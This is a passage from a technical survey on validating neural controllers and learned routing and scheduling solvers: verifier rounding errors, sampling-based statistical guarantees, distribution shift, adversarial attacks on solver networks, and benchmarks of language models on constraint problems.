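This kind of proof establishes safety but not completeness. A policy that keeps the truck parked at the depot forever is safe, since the truck never runs out of fuel, but it never reaches the goal. Showing that a policy always reaches its goal requires a different proof, such as one showing that some measure of the remaining work falls at every step.

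### Rounding errors and the size of networks

Exhaustive proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. Subtracting first leaves 1. A verifier and an aircraft computer that add the same terms in a different order can therefore compute different outputs for the same network.

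The verifier's calculations may be inexact as well. Katz and colleagues used ordinary rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error regularly and reset the calculation when it grew too large, but state that this does not guarantee correct results. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2020), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues deliberately exploited rounding errors to build networks that a leading verifier wrongly passed as robust. Such wrong results are probably rare in trained networks that nobody has tampered with, but a strict proof has to exclude them.

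Bak and Tran avoid most of this problem by running the actual network on each rounded input, but their method still uses ordinary arithmetic to compute where the aircraft were one second earlier. The near-collisions it finds are more reliable in this respect than its safety proofs, because replaying them with the original networks confirms them.

Size is the more common obstacle. Some verifiers can handle networks with hundreds of thousands of units, but they only check that small changes around one input do not alter the answer. Teuber and colleagues checked the networks' entire input range for level intruders, and in 2024 their largest network had 270 units. Comparable work on proofs without a time limit had not gone beyond 30 units. Small networks remain a common test case, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) again uses VCAS and its counterpart for horizontal turns, HCAS.

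Bak and Tran's method works for networks of any size, but the number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables. In their problem, halving all the rounding steps multiplies the number of starting cells by 32, from about 1.3 million to 41 million. A second intruder would add its position, speed and heading to the state variables.

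## Statistical validation by sampling, in simulation and on hardware

Sampling avoids the size limits of exhaustive verification. It needs no access to the network's weights, and the number of test runs doesn't depend on the number of units or state variables. In exchange, the guarantee allows a small share of failures.

### From every state to most states

Hertneck and colleagues introduced this approach for distilled MPC controllers. Instead of proving that the network's error stays below the robust solver's tolerance, η, in every state, they estimated how often it does so for a whole run:

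1. Draw a starting state at random from those in which the solver has a plan.
2. Simulate the system under the network's control. At every step, also solve the MPC problem and compare the two actions.
3. Count the run as a success if the difference never exceeds η before the state enters the terminal set, where the simple backup controller can take over.
4. Repeat this N times and calculate m, the share of successful runs.

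They count runs rather than steps because the states within a run depend on each other, while independently drawn starting states give independent runs. If μ is the true probability of success, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that m is off by ε or more:

P(|m − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²)

For 99% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.01 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(200) / 2N)

With 99% confidence, μ is then at least m − ε. The theorem for the robust solver applies to every successful run, so the system is stable and stays within its limits from at least that share of starting states.

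Their example was a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables, controlled by a coolant flow between 0 and 2. The tolerance η was 0.0051. After training on 1.6 million solved problems, the network succeeded in 99.87% of 34,980 runs, so about 45 runs exceeded the tolerance. Subtracting the margin ε, which is √(5.298/69,960) or about 0.0087, gives a guarantee for at least 99% of starting states. The whole procedure took roughly 500 hours on a four-core computer. The trained network took 3 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.71 seconds for the solver.

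Strictly, the stated confidence applies only if engineers fix the number of runs in advance. Hertneck and colleagues' procedure instead adds runs until the bound reaches the target or the number of runs reaches a maximum, and each extra check gives a poor network another chance to pass by luck.

### What 99% means for a dangerous machine

The 99% confidence means that a network succeeding from fewer than 99% of starting states would pass a single test by chance at most 1% of the time. The 99% coverage allows one run in a hundred to exceed the tolerance and so fall outside the proof. A reactor that starts up once a day could have three or four such runs a year, though they may still end safely.

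If a failure could kill someone, engineers might want a failure rate below one in a million. If the true rate were one in a million, the chance of N successful test runs in a row would be (1 − 0.000001)^N, which falls below 1% when N reaches about 4.6 million. If the engineers decide beforehand to allow one failure, they need about 6.6 million runs instead. At one minute per run, 4.6 million runs would take one real machine almost nine years, so in practice this many runs requires simulation.

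Hoeffding's inequality would require far more runs, about 2.6 trillion, because its margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. It does not account for the fact that success rates near 100% vary much less from sample to sample than rates near 50%.

### Stronger bounds from the same runs

Sambharya and Stellato (2024), in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, use a bound that does take this into account. If q is the observed failure rate and r the true one, then with confidence 1 − δ

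q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)) ≤ ln(2/δ) / N.

The left side measures how far apart the two rates are. For the reactor's 34,980 runs, this bound limits the failure rate to about 0.2% instead of 1%. Fewer than 1,000 runs with the same success rate would have been enough for the 99% guarantee.

Sambharya and Stellato study iterative solvers that stop after a fixed number of steps, and they count a run as a failure if its answer is not yet accurate enough. Worst-case theorems can greatly overestimate the number of steps needed. In one image-deblurring test, 217 steps were enough to bring 30% of the problems to a given accuracy. The bound from only ten sample problems was 383 steps, while the worst-case estimate was 80,932. However, samples alone can never prove a failure rate of zero, because the bound they give on it stays positive even if every run succeeds. For an ordinary solver,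 a convergence theorem can prove a rate of exactly zero after enough steps, so Sambharya and Stellato use whichever bound is tighter. A learned policy usually has no such theorem.

They also treat learned optimisers, in which training sets the solver's starting point or its steps. A network normally does better on its training problems than on new ones, so its training results can't serve as a test. Their method corrects for this with a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to weights drawn at random from a distribution. The bound adds a penalty that grows as training moves this distribution away from one chosen beforehand, and training minimises the bound. In their experiments, the guaranteed performance of the learned optimisers was better than the observed performance of the unlearned versions. But the guarantee covers the average over random weights, so an engineer who installs one fixed network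 would have to test it on fresh problems.

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, alternate between training and validation. If the guaranteed success rate misses the target, they enlarge the validation sample. If it still misses after a set number of attempts, they enlarge the training set or the network and train again. A network that reaches the target must do so again on a fresh sample, so that repeated checks on the first sample don't raise the chance of accepting a network that falls short. They require 99.999% confidence, so even after 100 rounds of retraining, that chance would be at most 0.1%.

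The test system was a simulated, unstable system with two state variables. The action could range from −2 to 2, and the tolerance was only 0.00026. After training on about 6 million solved problems, the network stayed within this tolerance in 90.95% of 100,000 runs. The target was 90%. The validation used an empirical Bernstein inequality, which takes into account the observed spread of the results and guarantees 90.5%, compared with 90.2% from Hoeffding's inequality. With 10,000 runs, both bounds fell below the target.

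The network did much better than the 90% guarantee, which would be poor for almost any machine. Yu and colleagues ran it from 500,000 random starting states, and it reached the target every time without breaking a limit. Treated as a separate test, these runs give a failure rate of at most one in about 43,000 in this simulation, at the same confidence. The earlier runs that exceeded the tolerance were apparently harmless.

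### Counting broken limits instead of errors

Engineers can therefore get a stronger result by checking directly whether each run obeys the limits. This also takes less computation, because they don't have to run the solver at every step for comparison. Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2019), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, did this for a simulated kite that tows a boat. The kite has to stay at least 100 metres up, but it pulls hardest close to that limit. Their solver plans for four combinations of extreme wind speed and glide ratio. Because it works from noisy estimates of the kite's position, even the solver sometimes lets the kite drop slightly below the limit, so it gave no strict guarantee that could carry over to the network.

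They trained four networks, each on a solver that kept a different safety margin above 100 metres, and tested all four on the same random runs of 60 seconds. Suppose engineers compare M controllers, accept up to k failures each and want a failure rate below ε with confidence 1 − δ. It is enough to make

N = (1/ε) × (k + ln(M/δ) + √(2k ln(M/δ)))

runs. With four controllers, three permitted failures, a failure rate of 2% and a confidence of 99.9999%, this comes to 1,388.

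| Safety margin | Runs that stayed above 100 metres | Average pull | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 metres | 660 of 1,388 | 227.5 kilonewtons | no |
| 2 metres | 1,380 of 1,388 | 226.0 kilonewtons | no |
| 4 metres | 1,385 of 1,388 | 224.2 kilonewtons | yes |
| 6 metres | 1,387 of 1,388 | 222.2 kilonewtons | yes |

Without a margin, the copy broke the limit in more than half of the runs. A margin of 4 metres was enough to pass and reduced the pull by only about 1.5%. For that network, Hoeffding's inequality would have guaranteed a success rate of only about 92% from the same runs.

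The guarantee covers 60 seconds, whereas the runs of Hertneck and colleagues end in a region where a proof covers all later time. If an hour's flight were like 60 independent runs, each with the permitted 2% failure rate, the kite would have about a 70% chance of dropping below the limit at least once. At the observed rate of three in 1,388, the chance would be about 12%.

### A robot arm that missed the criterion

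In *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2019) applied the method of Hertneck and colleagues to a real robot arm. The network's 11 inputs were the angles and speeds of four joints and the three coordinates of the target. They trained it on about 50 million solved problems. The network took about 1 millisecond per decision, 200 times faster than the solver, so the arm could respond within 40 milliseconds instead of 400 to 800.

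The validation failed, however, because the network met the error criterion at only about 90% of the sampled points, and a run counts as a success only if every point in it meets the criterion. If the points were independent, a two-second run of 50 steps would succeed with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. They are not independent, so the true figure could be much higher. Nubert and colleagues still acknowledge that 90% is not enough for a high-probability guarantee on whole runs.

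Nubert and colleagues saw no failures on the real arm, although the controller sometimes exceeded the limits on joint acceleration. They attribute these violations mainly to noisy measurements combined with a strong feedback term that they added to the planned action. To make learning easier, they had left out all obstacles except the robot itself. The arm never came close to a collision in thousands of runs with obstacles, but those runs used the solver rather than the network.

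Nubert and colleagues reserved part of the permitted error for differences between the model and the real arm. They measured these differences on sample movements, found a maximum of 0.06 and designed for 0.1. The differences tended to grow with acceleration, and the faster network used higher accelerations than the solver did. The allowance is therefore also an estimate, and it may be too small if the sample movements had lower accelerations than those in use.

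### Other trials on hardware

Schoellig and colleagues observe that only a few distilled MPC controllers have run on hardware, despite much theoretical work. Their examples come from power electronics, robotics and control units of the kind used in production cars.

The pendulum controller of De Baecke and colleagues also worked on a physical pendulum, at 250 decisions a second. It swung the pendulum up almost exactly as in simulation and kept it balanced, although the motor command oscillated rapidly near the upright position. Sensor noise and remaining differences between the model and the physical pendulum caused the oscillation. De Baecke and colleagues suggest filtering the network's output to reduce it.

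In *WarpMPC* (2026), networks trained on MPC data controlled a Crazyflie, a very small drone, and a robot arm that juggled a ping-pong ball. Generating the data for the more complicated problem took 44 minutes. Faster solving also makes large validation samples more practical when every step needs the solver's answer. *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots* (2025) used an even smaller robot, controlled by a network with two hidden layers of 8 to 128 units that copied a robust MPC controller. The researchers turned one simulated demonstration into 100,000 to 400,000 training pairs by adding nearby states, then refined the network with a few more demonstrations. Policies trained on three to six demonstrations flew best on the real robot.

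Hardware trials test what a simulation leaves out, such as real sensor noise and wear, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. A hundred flights without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

Replacing a solver with a network may also save too little time to justify losing the solver's guarantees. In the voltage-tracking tests of *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting* (2026), the network took 5.3 microseconds per step and the solver took 7.2. A better reason to use a network there is that it can copy a more finely discretised solver, which might itself be too slow to run in real time.

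### When the samples don't match real use

Every bound in this section applies only to the distribution the engineers sampled. Suppose a controller fails from every state in one corner of the operating region, and that corner holds 1% of the sampled starting states. If the machine in use starts there on one day in five, it fails on one day in five. More generally, if no starting state is more than ten times as likely in use as in validation, the failure rate can be at most ten times as high. If the factor is 100, a guarantee of 99% success no longer rules out failure on every run.

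Karg and colleagues tested their kite controller under three other distributions of starting positions, wind speeds and glide ratios. The kite broke the height limit in one of 1,388 runs in each of the first two tests and in three of 1,388 in the third, so the controller would have passed all three. It passed the third test, which included occasional extreme values, only narrowly. Ignoring the three worst runs, the kite came within 4 centimetres of the limit, compared with 32 centimetres in the original test. The changes were fairly mild, since most wind speeds and glide ratios still fell within the original ranges.

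A larger change, such as an unusually strong gust, could take the kite to states its network never learned. Networks trained on the solver's own flights had an average squared error of 0.0087 on similar flights but 0.21 across the whole region where the solver has a plan. Karg and colleagues consider the larger error acceptable because the kite normally stays near those flights.

More samples reduce only the error due to chance. Even a large sample can miss rare failures, as most batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters did for the aircraft networks when the vertical gap was closing. If the simulator is wrong, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate for the wrong system. In *Safety Meets Speed* (2025), when a simulated drone's mass rose from 1 to 1.2 kilograms, a neural version of an MPC controller began to stray and fluctuate as errors accumulated, while a version that adapted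 to the new mass stayed close to the original controller's path. No number of validation runs at 1 kilogram would have revealed the problem. Engineers can sample a different mass for each run, but they will only do so if they expect the mass to change.

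## Experiments on routing and scheduling under changed and adversarial instances

If a delivery firm trains a network on its current customers and later takes on ten times as many, or expands from a city into the countryside, the network's routes can become much longer than necessary. The routes can still be legal, because ordinary code around the network can rule out many illegal choices in advance.

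### Building an answer one step at a time

Many routing networks choose one city after another. Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues (2026), in *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers*, describe a version in which the network gives every pair of cities a score between 0 and 1. From city i, the tour continues to city j with probability

p_ij / (sum of p_ik over all unvisited cities k)

where p_ij is the score for the pair. For example, the scores for going from city A to B, C, D and E might be 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. If the tour has already visited B, the program ignores B's score and rescales the others to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Researchers call this masking. After the last city, the tour returns to its start.

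The result is always a legal tour, even if the network's weights are random. The guarantee comes from a few lines of code that work the same way on every map, so neither poor training nor distribution shift can break it. It also holds at any size. *GELD* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran one network on problems with up to 744,710 cities.

Masking can also enforce truck capacities. The program masks every customer whose order no longer fits in the truck, and the truck returns to the depot when nothing more fits. This always works if each order fits in an empty truck and there are enough trucks, but it can fail with a limited fleet. Suppose two trucks can each carry 10 units and four customers want 6, 5, 5 and 4. If the policy loads the first truck with 5 and 4, the remaining orders of 6 and 5 don't both fit in the second, although all four would have fit as 6 + 4 and 5 + 5.

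Time windows cause the same difficulty. Suppose customer A is an hour east of the depot and accepts deliveries until hour 3, while customer B is an hour west and accepts them until hour 1. A mask that checks only whether the truck can reach the next customer in time allows it to go to A first, and it then reaches B at hour 3, two hours late. Going to B first would have satisfied both customers. A mask that checks one step further ahead would prevent this mistake, but some mistakes only show up many steps later. A perfect mask would have to determine after each choice whether a legal route still exists, which is an NP-complete problem.

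In a job shop, each job is a fixed sequence of operations, and each operation needs a particular machine. A policy can repeatedly pick a job and schedule its next operation as early as possible. Without deadlines, every sequence of picks gives a legal schedule, because an operation can always wait for its machine. A network that outputs all the start times at once can produce an illegal schedule, because starting an operation a minute too early may leave two operations needing the same machine at once. Kotary and colleagues trained such a network in 2022, according to *Transformer-Based Flow Shop Scheduling Using MILP-Generated Training Data* (2026).

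### Larger problems

Solving large problems to optimality takes a lot of computation, so engineers often train a policy on small ones and hope that it also works on larger ones. Davidovitch and colleagues report a 2022 finding by Joshi, Cappart and colleagues that networks for the travelling salesman problem lose accuracy as the problems grow.

One reason is that typical distances change. With 100 random cities in a square of side 1, a city's nearest neighbour is about 0.05 away on average. With 10,000 cities the distance is about 0.005, which may make close neighbours hard for a network to distinguish. Davidovitch and colleagues measured the weight that an ordinary transformer, trained on 100 cities, gives to cities at different distances. It gave more weight to nearby cities on problems of the training size, but not on problems with 1,000 cities. A version that also received a graph of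 each city's nearest neighbours did so at both sizes.

More training data also helped in *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), which used Concorde, an exact travelling salesman solver, to label 60 million 100-city problems. In a smaller comparison, a network trained on 10 million of these problems had lower gaps on instances with 200, 500 and 1,000 cities than the same network trained on one million.

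Davidovitch and colleagues introduced ResizeCO, which first trains a network by imitation and then continues training it on larger problems without solved examples. The network generates several tours for each problem, a simple local search shortens them, and training makes the shorter ones more likely. The table compares ResizeCO with three other networks that also learned from solved examples, and with LKH-3, a leading classical heuristic that improves a tour by repeatedly exchanging some of its legs. The figures are average gaps relative to long runs of Concorde or LKH-3.

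| Solver | 500 cities (networks trained on 100) | 1,000 cities (trained on 500) | 10,000 cities (trained on 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LKH-3, shortest run | 0.118% | 0.139% | 0.085% |
| DIFUSCO | 3.27% | 2.27% | 3.18% |
| GenSCO | 3.88% | 0.245% | 24.97% |
| MaskCO | 3.99% | 0.662% | 5.26% |
| ResizeCO | 0.329% | 0.208% | 2.05% |

GenSCO's results show how misleading a single test can be. Its average gap was about a quarter of a percent on problems twice the training size, but 25% on problems ten times the training size. Using ten times as much computation at run time reduced the 25% gap only to 24.4%.

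ResizeCO had an advantage over the other three networks because it had practised on unsolved problems of the target size. At 500 cities, leaving out this practice raised its gap from 0.329% to 2.71%, and leaving out the imitation stage raised it to 2.29%. At 1,000 cities, the gap rose from 0.208% to 0.774% without the practice and to 2.75% without the imitation stage. The low gaps therefore depended on both stages, and imitation mattered more when the new problems were only twice the training size.

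Davidovitch and colleagues also tested routes for trucks with limited capacity. They compared ResizeCO with hybrid genetic search (HGS), a classical heuristic that combines and improves good sets of routes. ResizeCO's average gap to HGS was 3.18% with 500 customers, 2.76% with 1,000 and −0.096% with 10,000. The negative gap means ResizeCO's routes were slightly better on average, which is possible for legal routes because HGS doesn't prove that its routes are optimal. HGS took 512 hours on the largest test set and ResizeCO took 50 minutes. This is a success, but nobody knows how far either set of routes is from the best possible.

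These figures describe the network together with the search that follows it. *ML4CO-Bench-101* (Ma, Pan and colleagues), which compares learned methods for seven kinds of combinatorial problem, therefore analyses the network, the decoding of its output into a solution, and the post-processing separately. ResizeCO ends with a search that exchanges several legs of the tour at a time. Without this search, the gap at 500 cities rose from 0.329% to 0.456%.

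### Real maps

Training problems usually have cities spread evenly at random, whereas real customers cluster in towns and along roads. Davidovitch and colleagues trained their networks only on random maps, then tested them on two public benchmark collections, TSPLIB for the travelling salesman problem and CVRPLIB for routing trucks with limited capacity.

On TSPLIB problems with 400 to 657 cities, ResizeCO's average gap was 1.26%, almost four times its gap on random maps of similar size, even though it generated four tours per TSPLIB problem and only one per random map. On TSPLIB problems with 11,849 to 14,051 cities, the average gap was 5.40%, compared with 2.05% on random maps of 10,000 cities.

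On truck routing problems with 321 to 684 customers, ResizeCO's gap was 3.67%, close to the 3.18% on random maps. With 7,000 to 15,000 customers, the gap rose to 8.64%, although ResizeCO had slightly beaten its reference on random problems of about that size. MaskCO's gap on the same large problems was 18.37%. Part of the increase may come from stricter references, because researchers have spent years improving the best known routes for these public problems. Even so, the average gap on random maps was a poor guide to the gap on real ones.

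All of these routes were still legal, since the mask doesn't depend on the map. A firm using such a network would risk higher fuel bills but not missed customers. With time windows, though, the same shift could leave customers without a delivery.

### How early mistakes affect a schedule

The permutation flow shop is a simple setting in which to follow a mistake. All jobs pass through the machines in the same order, and each machine handles the jobs in the same sequence. Mezmaz and Danoy (2026), in *LM-GRASP*, give the standard formula for the time at which the k-th job finishes on machine i:

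C(i, k) = max( C(i − 1, k), C(i, k − 1) ) + p(i, k)

where p(i, k) is the job's processing time there. The job can start only when it has left the previous machine and the machine has finished the previous job.

Suppose three jobs must each run on one machine and then on a second. Job A needs 1 hour on the first machine and 5 on the second, job B needs 3 and 3, and job C needs 5 and 1. The order A, B, C finishes at hour 10, which is optimal because the second machine has 9 hours of work and can't start before hour 1. If a policy starts with A but then picks C, the jobs finish at hour 12. If it starts with C, the best possible finish is hour 14. A training loss that counts wrong choices weights both mistakes equally, although the early one adds twice as much delay. The effect depends on the problem, and an early mistake may add no delay if several orders are optimal.

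*Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018) used learned schedules as starting points for an optimiser and found that the overall quality of a schedule affected the optimiser much more than the number of individual mistakes in it. Engineers should therefore measure the quality of finished schedules as well as how often the policy agrees with the solver.

DAgger can expose a policy to the partial schedules that its own mistakes produce, but it may not be worth the extra solver time. In the patient-assignment problem of Gawas and colleagues, it helped mainly when the expert had full information about patients who had not yet arrived. The policy did not have this information, so it could not reproduce the expert's reasoning. When the expert planned with only the information available at the time, or for several possible futures, one round of cloning already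 worked well. Experts that planned for several futures produced the best policies.

### Imitation, rewards and self-labelling in scheduling

*Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies behaviour cloning to job shop scheduling. A constraint-programming solver finds optimal schedules for small problems, and the network learns to predict which available operations are optimal at each step. Ingimundardottir and Runarsson had earlier trained a much simpler linear model to copy an expert that always chose an optimal operation.

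Reinforcement learning doesn't need optimal solutions as labels, because the policy learns from the length of its own schedules. *RL4CO* (2023) argues that training on optimal solutions becomes impractical for large problems, those with many constraints, and new ones with no known optimal solutions. In *Learning to Dispatch for Job Shop Scheduling via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), policies trained on 20 or 30 jobs and 20 machines scheduled 50 and 100 jobs much better than traditional rules such as "shortest operation first". The policy trained on 20 jobs did only slightly worse than the one trained on 30.

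That comparison used randomly generated problems. *Learning to schedule job-shop problems* (2021) tested another policy trained by reinforcement learning on seven families of public benchmark problems. The policy had the lowest average error on five families and was within 0.1 percentage points of the best traditional rule on the other two. However, both the policy and the rules did much worse on some families than on others. Performance on one family is therefore a poor predictor of performance on another, even for a policy that handles larger problems well.

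Self-labelling lies between imitation and reinforcement learning. The policy generates several answers and is trained on the best or an improved one as if a solver had supplied it. Corsini and colleagues proposed this for the job shop in 2024. Davidovitch and colleagues tested a self-labelling method for routing, SIT, whose average gap on 500 cities was 0.947%. The two networks that also build tours city by city but were trained on solved examples, BQ-NCO and LEHD, had gaps of 1.19% and 1.53%. This doesn't show that self-labelling is generally better, because SIT used the available model trained nearest to the test size, while the other two were tested on larger problems than they were trained on.

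The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) reports that a network trained to copy a heuristic for permutation flow shops also worked well on problems much larger than those in its training data. However, even a perfect copy of the heuristic would not guarantee optimal schedules.

Mezmaz and Danoy avoid the shift between training and use by training a new network for every problem, which gives up the speed that usually motivates distillation. Their program generates schedules and improves them with local search. It then trains a small transformer to imitate the best ones, uses the transformer to generate new starting schedules, and repeats. They tested it on ten problems with 50 jobs and 20 machines, five of which have no known optimum. Within five hours per run, the program found schedules 28.4 time units shorter on average than the same search without a network on the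 same hardware, though the results varied enough that the ranges overlapped.

### Adversarial problems with known answers

Testers can look for rare failures that an average hides by searching for the changes to a problem that hurt the network most, but they then have to solve each changed problem to know whether the network's answer is wrong. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, found changes whose effect on the correct answer follows from a short proof, so the solver runs only once, on the original problem.

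They first attacked NeuroSAT, a network that predicts whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false values makes it true. A formula is a list of clauses that must all hold. For example,

(a or b or not c) and (a or c)

has two clauses, and setting a to true satisfies both. The entries within a clause, such as "b" and "not c", are its literals. Three kinds of change preserve the answer:

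- In a satisfiable formula with a known solution, the attacker can add or remove any literals, as long as each clause keeps at least one that is true in that solution. In the example, everything except the two a's can change.
- In an unsatisfiable formula, the attacker can remove literals, as long as no clause becomes empty. Each removal takes away one way of satisfying a clause, so it can't make the formula satisfiable.
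- The attacker can also add any clauses to an unsatisfiable formula, because more requirements can't make an impossible set of requirements possible.

To find the most damaging changes, Geisler and colleagues gave each literal a weight between 0 and 1, treating it as partly present, so that they could calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error. They adjusted the weights over up to 500 steps to increase that error, then turned them back into definite additions and removals and kept the most harmful of 20 versions.

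NeuroSAT, trained on formulas with 10 to 40 variables and labels from an exact solver, was right on 89% of new formulas made in the same way. Random changes reduced its accuracy only to 86%, but adversarial attacks reduced it to 50%. Accuracy fell most on satisfiable formulas, dropping below 20% when the attack could change 5% of the literals. Under the same limit, an attack with a single adjustment step reduced it to 26%. Changing 0.2% of the literals made the network misclassify more than half of the satisfiable formulas.

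In these cases NeuroSAT wrongly reports that no solution exists, a loss of completeness that checking the answer cannot reveal. Attacks on unsatisfiable formulas succeeded less often, but removing literals still worked in about 30% of cases.

### Adding cities to a solved tour

For the travelling salesman problem, Geisler and colleagues add cities. Suppose the shortest tour goes directly from P to Q. Inserting a new city Z between them adds a detour of

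d(P, Z) + d(Z, Q) − d(P, Q)

where d is the distance. If the corresponding detour is longer for every other pair of cities, the new shortest tour is the old one with Z between P and Q.

To prove this, suppose the new shortest tour had Z between two other cities, R and S. Removing Z would leave a tour of the original cities, which can't be shorter than the old shortest tour. The new tour would therefore be at least as long as the old one plus the detour between R and S. But inserting Z between P and Q gives a shorter tour, which is a contradiction.

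For instance, four cities at the corners of a square with sides of 10 kilometres have a shortest tour of 40 kilometres. A fifth city lies one kilometre above the midpoint of the bottom side. Inserting it between the two bottom corners adds about 0.2 kilometres, while the next-best pair would add about 1.25. The new shortest tour is therefore about 40.2 kilometres. For 20 cities, the attacker needs to check only 190 pairs, and can add more cities one at a time in the same way.

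One of the networks attacked, DTSP, predicts whether a tour within a given length exists. Its training problems had 20 to 40 cities, and the given length was always 2% above or below that of the shortest tour. When a short enough tour existed, adding five cities made the network's prediction wrong in most cases. As with NeuroSAT, the usual error was predicting that no solution existed when one did.

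The other network, ConvTSP, scores the possible legs of a tour, and a simple search builds the tour from these scores. With 20 cities and five added ones, its tours were still legal, but their average gap rose above 2%. Farthest insertion, a classical rule that repeatedly adds the city farthest from the current partial tour, has an average gap of 2.3% on unmodified problems. The attack therefore removed most of the network's advantage over a very simple method. The possible damage may be greater, because the attack maximised the error in the scores instead of the length of the tour.

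### What adversarial training repaired

Geisler and colleagues then trained NeuroSAT for ten more rounds, with changes to 5% of the training formulas. They had to use weaker attacks than in the tests because stronger ones made the network worse. For comparison, they trained another network on 10% more ordinary data.

| Test formulas | Ordinary training | 10% more data | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
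| 10–40 variables | 89.1% | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| 10–40 variables, under attack | 50.0% | 49.6% | 54.0% |
| 50–100 variables | 81.1% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| 50–100 variables, under attack | 39.4% | 37.9% | 44.4% |
| 100–300 variables | 64.4% | 65.3% | 67.0% |
| SATLIB, a public benchmark | 66.1% | 66.2% | 63.7% |

The extra training helped on larger formulas as well as under attack, so the changed formulas were more useful than more of the same kind of data. But the gains were small, and the network still failed on almost half of the attacked formulas of the original size. Its average accuracy on SATLIB fell, although those results varied a lot between training runs.

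Adversarial training often makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures. Geisler and colleagues proved that this trade-off is not necessary for solvers, because every changed problem has a definite correct answer and a perfect solver would get all of them right. Their proof shows that an accurate and robust solver can exist, but not that a small network can be one or that training will find it.

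A delivery firm is unlikely to face an opponent who knows its network's weights and places new customers to make it perform badly. The small effect of random changes suggests that the worst cases are rare among ordinary problems. For a firm that cares about average cost, these attacks are therefore mainly a way to find useful training examples. They matter more if someone relies on the network to determine that no solution exists, because each attacked formula is a valid problem that an exact solver would still answer correctly.

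### Language models as direct solvers

Some people use general language models in the same role as policies distilled from a solver. These models usually write their answers as text, without a mask that forbids illegal choices. Two benchmarks from 2026 tested them on producing complete answers without a solver and counted illegal answers separately from poor ones.

In *ConstraintBench*, Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026) gave six models 200 business problems in ten areas, including vehicle routing, job-shop scheduling and crew assignment. A program checked every constraint and compared the cost or profit with a proven optimum from the solver Gurobi.

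| Model | Legal answers | Average gap of legal answers | Legal and within 0.1% of optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 65.0% | 4.8% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.0% | 6.2% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5% | 6.0% | 12.5% |
| o4-mini | 50.5% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 4.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44.5% | 5.2% | 8.5% |

The models' main weakness was breaking constraints; their feasible answers were usually good. Results varied greatly by problem type. For job shops, GPT-5.2-pro gave a feasible schedule in 95% of cases and an optimal one in 70%. For vehicle routing, 65% of its answers were feasible and none was optimal. It never produced a feasible crew assignment. Tso and colleagues had discarded every instance that Gurobi couldn't solve to proven optimality in time, so results might be worse on harder instances.

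*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,132 scheduling problems from standard research collections, rewritten as ordinary text. GPT-5.5 gave legal schedules for 55.9% of them, the next-best model for 29.5%, and the average model for 15.2%. GPT-5.5 almost always succeeded on job-shop problems, including all 80 of the hardest. In project scheduling, where activities share limited resources, it found a legal schedule for only 8 of 200 hard problems in the simpler version.

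Rewording a problem, like the changes in the attacks on NeuroSAT, leaves its correct answer unchanged. Sharma and Sharma took 470 of the problems and compared a plain description with one that reordered the constraints, renamed the jobs and rephrased the sentences. GPT-5.5's share of legal schedules fell from 84.0% to 61.5%. They also tested each change alone and compared its effect with the variation between repeated rewordings of the same kind. Reordering the constraints was the only change whose effect clearly exceeded this variation in several models, and GPT-5.5 was not one of them. Its large drop appeared only when all the changes were combined.

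The mean gap was also misleading. In the plain version, GPT-5.5's legal schedules had a median gap of 4.3% but a mean of 747%, so a few were extremely poor. Part of this may be because, in problems that count penalty points, the percentage gap can be very large when the best schedule has few points. If the best schedule has 2 points and the model's has 100, the gap is 4,900%.

Neither benchmark allowed the models tools, and Sharma and Sharma mostly kept the default settings, so longer reasoning might improve the results. The tests also left out newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do appear in *FrontierOR* (2026), where models write an algorithm instead of an answer. Depending on the model, the algorithm was at least as fast as Gurobi and came within 1% of its result on between 4% and 39% of the large problems. The correctness of an answer then depends on the program,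 which engineers can inspect and test before use.

Output constraints can protect language models in roughly the way a mask does. *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) restricts the text to a valid format and then repairs any answer that breaks a rule. All the resulting answers to seven kinds of NP-hard problem were legal. The format alone could not have ensured this, because a correctly formatted schedule can still put two jobs on one machine at the same time.

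### Average gaps and classical heuristics

Learned solvers can be defended on the grounds that their average gaps are often small and that classical heuristics also lack useful worst-case bounds. Neither LKH-3 nor HGS comes with a proof that each answer is within a fixed margin of the optimum, such as 5%, so a firm that already uses one of them loses no such proof by switching to a network. Davidovitch and colleagues write that diffusion-based networks now match or beat hand-designed heuristics on problems like those in their training data.

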